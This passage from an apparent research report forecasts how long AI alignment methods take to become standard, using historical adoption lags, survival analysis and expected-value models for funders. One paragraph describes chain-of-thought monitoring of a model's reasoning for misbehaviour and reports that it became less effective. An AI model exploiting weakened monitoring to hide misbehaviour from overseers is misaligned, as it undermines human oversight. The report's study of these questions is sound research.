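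Neither study looked at alignment methods in particular. Developers can test a method on their newest models before release, so the delay probably affects them much less than it affects regulators, auditors and academics. An academic who wants a company to adopt a method may have to rely on results from a model the company has already withdrawn.

### How far the adjustment narrows a forecast

Nobody has measured the speed factors for any of the five stages, so the ranges in the next table are guesses that seem compatible with the evidence on both sides. The table applies them to the same hypothetical technology.

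| Stage | Years in the older industry | Lowest and highest speed factor | Years for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacing old units | 4 | 20 | 0.2 |
| Gathering evidence | 3 | 1 to 10 | 0.3 to 3 |
| Deciding | 2 | 1 to 4 | 0.5 to 2 |
| Engineering | 1 | 5 to 20 | 0.05 to 0.2 |
| Total | 10 | | About 1 to 5.4 |

If these guesses are about right, the adjustment rules out both the original ten years and the half year that comes from dividing by 20. But a funder with four years still can't tell from it whether the method will arrive in time. The fourth premise is therefore only roughly true. Forecasters can correct for the speed of AI, but the corrected lag is uncertain by a factor of about five even when they know the historical lag exactly.

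Almost all of that uncertainty comes from two stages. Gathering evidence accounts for 2.7 of the 4.35 years between the two totals, and deciding accounts for another 1.5. A forecaster would learn more by finding out how developers decide that a method is good enough than by better estimating how often they release models, although release dates are much easier to find.

### Methods that expire

A short lag can still be dangerous if models change quickly. Two years is a third of a six-year car design cycle, but it covers four generations of AI models if a developer replaces them every six months. Suppose the older industry in the invented example brought out a new generation every ten years, so its ten-year lag lasted one generation. AI development is 20 times as fast, with a new generation every six months, so almost six generations would come out during the 2.9-year lag before developers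 adopted the method.

Adoption lags are better measured in model generations if most of the danger comes from new capabilities, since each release without the method is another chance for something to go wrong. Years are the better unit if harm builds up steadily while people use a model.

Older safety devices seldom stopped working because the product improved. A three-point belt protects a driver in a new car much as it did in 1959. But an alignment method may stop working on newer models, particularly if it relies on a weakness or tendency of current ones. Chain-of-thought monitoring may be at risk. In this method, a person or another AI system checks the reasoning a model writes before answering for signs of misbehaviour. In September 2026 OpenAI reported reduced chain-of-thought monitorability, meaning this reasoning had become less useful for catching problems.

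Chain-of-thought monitoring requires few resources and can be added to a finished model, so a forecaster would have expected developers to adopt it quickly. But an adoption table would still list it as in use even if it no longer caught much misbehavior. For methods like this, a forecaster needs to estimate both when developers will adopt them and how long they will keep working.

The two estimates can be multiplied if they are independent. Suppose each new generation has a 15% chance of making a method useless. The chance that the method still works after four generations is then 0.85⁴, or 52%. If there is an 80% chance that developers will be using it in two years, the chance that it will be both in use and still working is about 42%.

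The 15% figure is invented, and some methods last much longer than it implies. RLHF has been used in products since January 2022, across many generations of models. The methods that Chen and colleagues' agents found also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. That is mildly encouraging, but models change in more than size from one generation to the next.

Short generations also give developers more opportunities to drop a method that still works, because they incur a training method's alignment tax again with each new model. A developer with a 95% chance of keeping the method at each new generation has only a 60% chance of still using it after ten generations, or five years.

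## Turning the cases into a probability forecast

A funder choosing between alignment methods needs the probability that developers will adopt each one in time. The funder can estimate it from past adoption lags only if those lags vary little enough to be informative, which is the third premise. The eight fully dated physical technologies took between 4 and 31 years to go from a working demonstration to standard practice, and the seven software defences took between 4.5 and at least 21 years. These ranges are wide even though they exclude nearly every technology that failed to spread.

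### What a sample of successes leaves out

*How long does innovation and commercialisation in the energy sectors take?* (Gross, Hanna and colleagues, 2018) measured how long 13 technologies, including the car, the mobile phone and nuclear power, took to get from the first laboratory test to "widespread commercialisation", defined as 20% of the largest number ever in use. The lags ran from 20 to 69 years, with a median of 32. Gross and colleagues deliberately chose only commercial successes with good records. About half of these successes reached widespread use within 32 years, so the chance that a new energy technology will do so is below 50%, because it may never succeed.

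The end point also produced some odd results. The car's lag is 69 years because Americans owned 258 million household vehicles in 2014 and first owned more than a fifth of that number in 1954. If the number of cars keeps growing, repeating the calculation in 20 years will give an even longer lag for the same invention.

Medical researchers have sampled in both directions. Contopoulos-Ioannidis and colleagues worked backwards in a 2008 study that the website Science-Based Medicine quotes at length. They started with treatments that very highly cited studies had claimed were effective, and traced each one back to its first description or patent. The median lag between that first record and the highly cited study was 24 years, and the middle half of the lags fell between 14 and 44. The median was 44 years for treatments that later research contradicted or weakened, and 17 for those that held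 up. This sample can't show how many promising treatments never became famous. The lag also ends at the famous study, and doctors may have started using the treatment long before or after it.

*Evolution and Translation of Research Findings* (Ioannidis, 2006) describes a count that ran forwards from 101 articles, published from 1979 to 1983, that clearly promised a major clinical use for a laboratory finding. By 2003, 27 of the technologies had been through a published randomised trial, five were in licensed use and one was in wide use. Tracing only that one success backwards would give a valid lag but wouldn't reveal the other 100. The forward count's weakness is that it stopped after 20 to 24 years, and half of the famous treatments in the backward count took longer than that.

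In the forward count, human testing was also about ten times as likely when the original report had authors from industry. That fits the record of alignment methods, most of which reached products through the company that invented them. A more recent review, *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality*, followed 1,257 studies of treatments for acute injuries in small rodents and found that 20% led to human trials.

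The best sample for a forecaster would include everyone who could have adopted a technology, whether or not they did. *A model of market entry in an emerging technology market*, by Sinha and Noble, comes close to this for cash machines, with data on more than 3,500 entrants and non-entrants. The equivalent for AI would be a list of every alignment method published in, say, 2022 and what happened to each, but nobody seems to have made one.

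### Counting methods that are still waiting

Even a complete list would contain censored cases, in which the method had not been adopted when last observed. Leaving them out makes adoption look too fast, because methods that take longer to be adopted are the most likely to be censored. *Survival Analysis Part I* (Clark, Bradburn and colleagues, 2003) explains the usual remedy, the Kaplan–Meier estimate, which medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a study. Each case counts for as long as it was observed and then drops out of the calculation.

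In a made-up example, developers adopted five of ten methods, after 1, 1, 2, 3 and 5 years. The other five were still unadopted when last observed, after 2, 4, 6, 8 and 8 years. At each adoption time, the forecaster counts only the methods still under observation and divides the number that remain unadopted by the number that were unadopted just before. The forecaster then multiplies these fractions together.

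| Year | Waiting just before | Adopted | Fraction left waiting | Estimated share still unadopted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 2 | 8/10 | 80% |
| 2 | 8 | 1 | 7/8 | 70% |
| 3 | 6 | 1 | 5/6 | 58% |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 3/4 | 44% |

The count falls from 8 to 6 between years 2 and 3 because developers adopted one method in year 2 and another was last observed then. A case last observed at the same time as an adoption still counts as waiting at that time, following the convention in *Using interpretable survival analysis to assess hospital length of stay*. The share still unadopted first falls below half in year 5, so the corrected median is 5 years, compared with 2 years among the five adopted methods alone.

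A single censored case can change the median in a small sample. Gross and colleagues included LED lights with a lag of 24 years, although they acknowledge that LEDs had not reached the threshold and made up only 0.6% of the bulbs in British homes in 2016. If LEDs are treated as censored, an estimated 50.8% of technologies are still below the threshold at 32 years, so the median moves to 39 years, the lag of the next technology on the list.

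The estimate can also fail to produce a median. *Analysis of animal-to-human translation* (Ineichen, Furrer and colleagues, 2024) applied it to 367 therapies tested in animals. Fewer than half had reached a human study, so there was no overall median. Among the therapies that did advance, the median time was 5 years to a human study, 7 to a randomised trial and 10 to approval. Only 14 of the 367 had been approved, so the ten-year figure describes about 4% of the therapies. Nearly a third of the therapies that reached human studies had their first animal experiment afterwards, much as OpenAI released o1 before publishing deliberative alignment.

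Alignment methods have the same problem. Of the eleven methods dated earlier in this report, including three proposals without confirmed use, only RLHF has clearly become standard practice. RLHF took about six years, and only three of the other ten methods are that old. The Kaplan–Meier estimate therefore has 75% of methods still not standard after six years, and it gives no median adoption time. The seven methods published since 2022 don't affect this figure because they are less than six years old.

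Clark and colleagues warn that the calculation is valid only if the cases that drop out have the same prospects as those that remain. Recent alignment methods drop out because they are new. They may well spread faster than methods from 2016 to 2018 did, since developers now have products to put them in, and if they do, 75% is too pessimistic for them.

### Separating whether from when

A forecast has to answer two questions: will developers ever adopt the method, and how long will they take if they do? A simple model keeps these apart:

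P(adopted by year t) = p × Φ((ln t − μ)/σ).

Here p is the share of methods that developers ever adopt. The rest of the formula is a lognormal distribution for the lags of those methods, with many short lags and a long tail of longer ones. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, μ is the logarithm of the median lag and σ measures the spread. Statisticians call models of this form mixture cure models and have used them since the 1940s, mostly for diseases that never return in some patients. Those cured patients correspond to the methods that nobody adopts.

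Suppose, purely for illustration, that p is 50% and σ is 1. The chance of adoption by year three is then about 33% if the median lag is 2 years and about 1.4% if it is 20 years. The next table starts from a median of 6 years and changes one input at a time.

| Inputs | Adopted by year 3 | Adopted by year 30 |
|---|---|---|
| p = 50%, median 6 years, σ = 1 | 12% | 47% |
| p between 25% and 75% | 6% to 18% | 24% to 71% |
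| Median between 20 and 2 years | 1.4% to 33% | 33% to 50% |
| σ between 0.5 and 1.5 | 4% to 16% | 50% to 43% |

The median lag matters most when the deadline is near, so a funder who expects dangerous systems in a few years should worry more about how long adoption takes. One who expects them in 30 years should mainly ask whether developers will use the method at all, because the share ever adopted matters most when the deadline is far away.

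A short record isn't enough to distinguish the share of methods that developers will ever adopt from the speed at which they adopt them. In one model, developers adopt half of all methods, with a median of 2 years and σ of 1. In another, they adopt every method, with a median of 5.9 years and σ of 1.5. Both put adoption at 12% in year one, 24 or 25% in year two and 33% in year three, so even three years of perfect data would not show which was right. By year thirty, the first model gives 50% and the second 86%.

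*A Tutorial for Evaluating Cure Model Appropriateness* (Mudunkotuwa, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) shows the same difficulty in a leukaemia trial. Over seven years, the share of patients without a relapse, treatment failure or death levelled off, which suggested that some were cured. With the same data cut off at one year, the share was still falling, with no sign of where it would stop. The tutorial also cites a reanalysis of six cancer trials, each at two dates, in which early estimates of average survival sometimes changed considerably, in no predictable direction.

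### Pooling the three groups

A forecaster could treat the physical, software and alignment cases as one group, which assumes that a train brake and a training method spread in the same way. Using only the alignment cases would leave one completed lag. Partial pooling is a compromise that estimates the groups together and uses data from the other groups to inform the estimate for a group with few cases. It works best on the logarithms of the lags, because the model then compares lags proportionally.

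1. Find the typical lag in each group. The geometric mean is convenient, since it equals the median of a lognormal distribution.
2. Measure σ, the spread of cases within groups. For the physical and software cases together it is 0.70, which puts about two-thirds of cases within a factor of two of the typical lag.
3. Choose τ, the spread between the typical lags of different groups.
4. Move each group's estimate towards the overall average, keeping a weight of τ²/(τ² + σ²/n) on the group's own n cases.

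Three groups provide very little information about τ, especially when one of them has a single case. When groups are few, *Prior distributions for variance parameters in hierarchical models* (Gelman, 2006) recommends the half-t family of starting assumptions, which can favour modest values without ruling out large ones. The table takes a cruder approach and fixes τ at 0.5. RLHF's own lag then gets a weight of 0.25/(0.25 + 0.49), or about 34%.

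The historical lags also need correcting for speed before they can be pooled with a lag from AI. The table divides them by 2.2, which is the speed-up in the invented stage-by-stage example when the time to replace old units is excluded.

| Group | Cases | Typical lag | Corrected for speed | Weight on own cases | Pooled estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical | 8 | 14 years | 6.5 years | 80% | 6.3 years |
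| Software | 7 | 9.8 years | 4.5 years | 78% | 4.7 years |
| Alignment | 1 | 6 years | 6 years | 34% | 5.7 years |

Rust's lag is entered as 14 years, its minimum, so the software figure is slightly too low. The alignment estimate stays between about 5.5 and 6 years whatever the value of τ. The divisor matters far more. The pooled estimate for alignment is 8.7 years with no correction for speed and 3 years with a speed-up of 7, roughly the most that the earlier guesses allow. Pooling can't correct inconsistent dating, and Morris and colleagues found few comparable lags in a much larger literature.

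The forecast for a single new method has to include both the variation between methods and the uncertainty about the typical lag. For a method that developers eventually adopt, this gives an 80% range of about 2 to 17 years. About 34% of such methods would be standard practice within four years and 75% within ten. The range is still too narrow, because it treats the divisor that corrects for speed as known. Without that correction, the range is 3 to 26 years.

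The physical and software cases are nearly all successes, so they can't be used to estimate p, the share of alignment methods that developers ever adopt. Of the four alignment methods published before 2020, one has become standard. If every value of p seemed equally likely beforehand, one success in four gives an average of (1 + 1)/(4 + 2), or 33%, with an 80% range of 11% to 58%.

| Deadline | p = 11% | p = 33% | p = 58% |
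|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 4% | 11% | 20% |
| 10 years | 8% | 25% | 44% |

The 33% estimate could be too low, because counting one success in four treats three old proposals as permanent failures, and developers could still adopt debate or one of the other two. It could also be too high, since people remember these four cases because they attracted attention. A typical paper from an outside group probably has a much smaller chance of adoption, perhaps closer to 5%, the share of therapies that won approval in the study by Ineichen and colleagues.

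Waiting longer would improve the estimate of p only slowly. Mudunkotuwa and colleagues describe a rule of thumb for judging whether a study has lasted long enough to estimate p. Applied to adoption, the rule takes the share of methods not yet adopted among those that eventually will be, and divides it by the share not yet adopted among all methods. The result should be below 0.05. For this forecast, it is 0.25/0.75, or 0.33, after ten years. *A parametric framework for assessing and estimating sufficient follow-up time* (2026) notes that the rule does not give the follow-up time a study would need. Solving the forecast's own formula for that time gives about 26 years.

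The third premise is only partly true. A range of 2 to 17 years doesn't help us judge whether a method that developers will certainly adopt can be standard within four years. But the forecast is more definite once it includes the chance that they never adopt the method. Even with p at 58% and a speed-up of 7, the chance of standard practice within four years is only about 37%. To be confident that a new method will spread across the industry in that time, a funder needs evidence specific to the method, such as a negative alignment tax.

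This forecast is for the time until a method becomes standard practice. First deployment can come within months, as it did for several in-house methods. A funder who mainly cares about one company's models should forecast the time to first deployment instead.

### Testing the forecast on known cases

A forecaster can check the method with a leave-one-out test, which predicts each case's lag from all the others. The 15 physical and software lags are enough for a rough version that doesn't correct for speed. Each forecast uses the average and spread of the logarithms of the other 14 lags to set an 80% range. The low end of this range is typically between 4 and 5 years, and the high end is about 30.

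If the ranges were right, about 12 of the 15 lags should fall inside them, but only ten do. Nuclear locks and TLS 1.3 were adopted faster than their ranges predicted, and air brakes, train control and tractor rollover protection were adopted more slowly. Ground proximity warning is only just inside, at 5 years against a lower limit of 4.9. Even if the ranges were right, ten or fewer lags would fall inside them about 16% of the time, so this is at most a hint that the ranges are too narrow. The ten include Rust, which is not yet standard and will fall outside its range if that is still true in about 2045.

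In the test, knowing whether a technology was physical or software did not improve the forecasts. Forecasts based only on other cases in the same group were typically wrong by a factor of 1.90, compared with 1.85 for forecasts based on all the other cases. With 15 cases this difference means little, but it does not support the idea that a closer reference class would have narrowed the range. Earlier tests of forecasting by analogy also found large errors between similar products.

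Leave-one-out tests are also too generous, because they let a forecaster use cases from the future. The forecast for the 1869 air brake, for example, draws on a web protocol from 2016. A stricter test uses only what was known at the time. In June 2017, when Christiano and colleagues published RLHF, ten of the 15 technologies had already become standard, with a median lag of 11 years. A forecaster using that median would have expected RLHF to become standard in 2028, about five years later than it did. Dividing the median by 2.2 gives 5 years, much closer to the six it actually took. But the divisor dates from long after RLHF's lag was known, so the close match is very little evidence that the adjustment works.

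Nearly all the cases are on the list because they succeeded, so none of these tests can check p. A forecaster can still write down predictions for methods whose outcome is unknown. On the central numbers here, one or two of the seven alignment methods published since 2022 should become standard practice within ten years of publication. Four or more would suggest that the forecast is too pessimistic, although that result would partly reflect how the seven were chosen, since all of them had already reached a product. Writing the prediction down now also prevents a forecaster from quietly changing the date later. Forecasts of slow adoption do change, as HLDI's did for stability control.

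### Choosing between two methods

To use the forecast, a funder multiplies the benefit a method would bring by the chance that developers adopt it before it is needed. The deadline is uncertain too, so the funder averages over possible dates:

Expected value = benefit × the sum, over each possible deadline T, of P(deadline is T) × P(adopted by T).

Suppose dangerous systems are equally likely to arrive in four years or in ten. An ambitious method would be worth 100 units if it were standard practice by then, and a modest one would be worth 40. All the inputs below are invented, and σ is 1 for both methods.

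| | Ambitious method | Modest method |
|---|---|---|
| Share ever adopted (p) | 40% | 70% |
| Median lag if adopted | 12 years | 3 years |
| Adopted within 4 years | 5.4% | 43% |
| Adopted within 10 years | 17% | 62% |
| Average chance | 11.3% | 52.5% |
| Benefit if adopted in time | 100 | 40 |
| Expected value | 11.3 | 21.0 |

If adopted, the ambitious method would bring two and a half times the benefit of the modest one, but after accounting for the adoption forecast, the modest method has almost twice the expected value. If the modest method were worth only 15 units, its expected value would be 7.9 and the ambitious method would stay ahead. The ranking changes when the ambitious method's benefit is about 4.7 times the modest one's, so a funder needs precise benefit estimates only if the ratio is close to that.

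Uncertainty about the deadline matters most for the slower, ambitious method, which gets about three-quarters of its expected value from the possibility that dangerous systems take ten years to arrive. In the second example, where the modest method is worth 15 units, the ambitious one has the higher expected value unless the funder puts the chance of a four-year deadline above about 89%. In the first example, the modest method is better under either deadline.

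The formula assumes that the speed of adoption doesn't depend on the deadline. But rapid progress in AI that brings the deadline forward might also speed up adoption, or it might slow adoption by leaving developers too busy competing to add anything that delays them. A funder who expects either effect should use a different adoption forecast for each deadline.

The formula also counts a method's benefit in full even if the method becomes standard the day before the deadline. This is reasonable if all the danger comes at once. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a period in which the risk of catastrophe continues from month to month and safety knowledge reduces all the risk that comes after it, so knowledge gained earlier protects more. If benefit grows with the years a method is in use before the deadline, the ambitious method in the example has to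 be worth about 6 times as much as the modest one to be the better choice, instead of 4.7 times. In the second example it is worth 6.7 times as much, so it is still the better choice, but only narrowly.

A funder can also try to speed up adoption. If paying for engineering work or a cheaper version halved the ambitious method's median lag to six years, its average chance of adoption would rise from 11.3% to 20.8%. Its expected value would then be almost the same as that of the 40-unit modest method, even if it worked no better than before.
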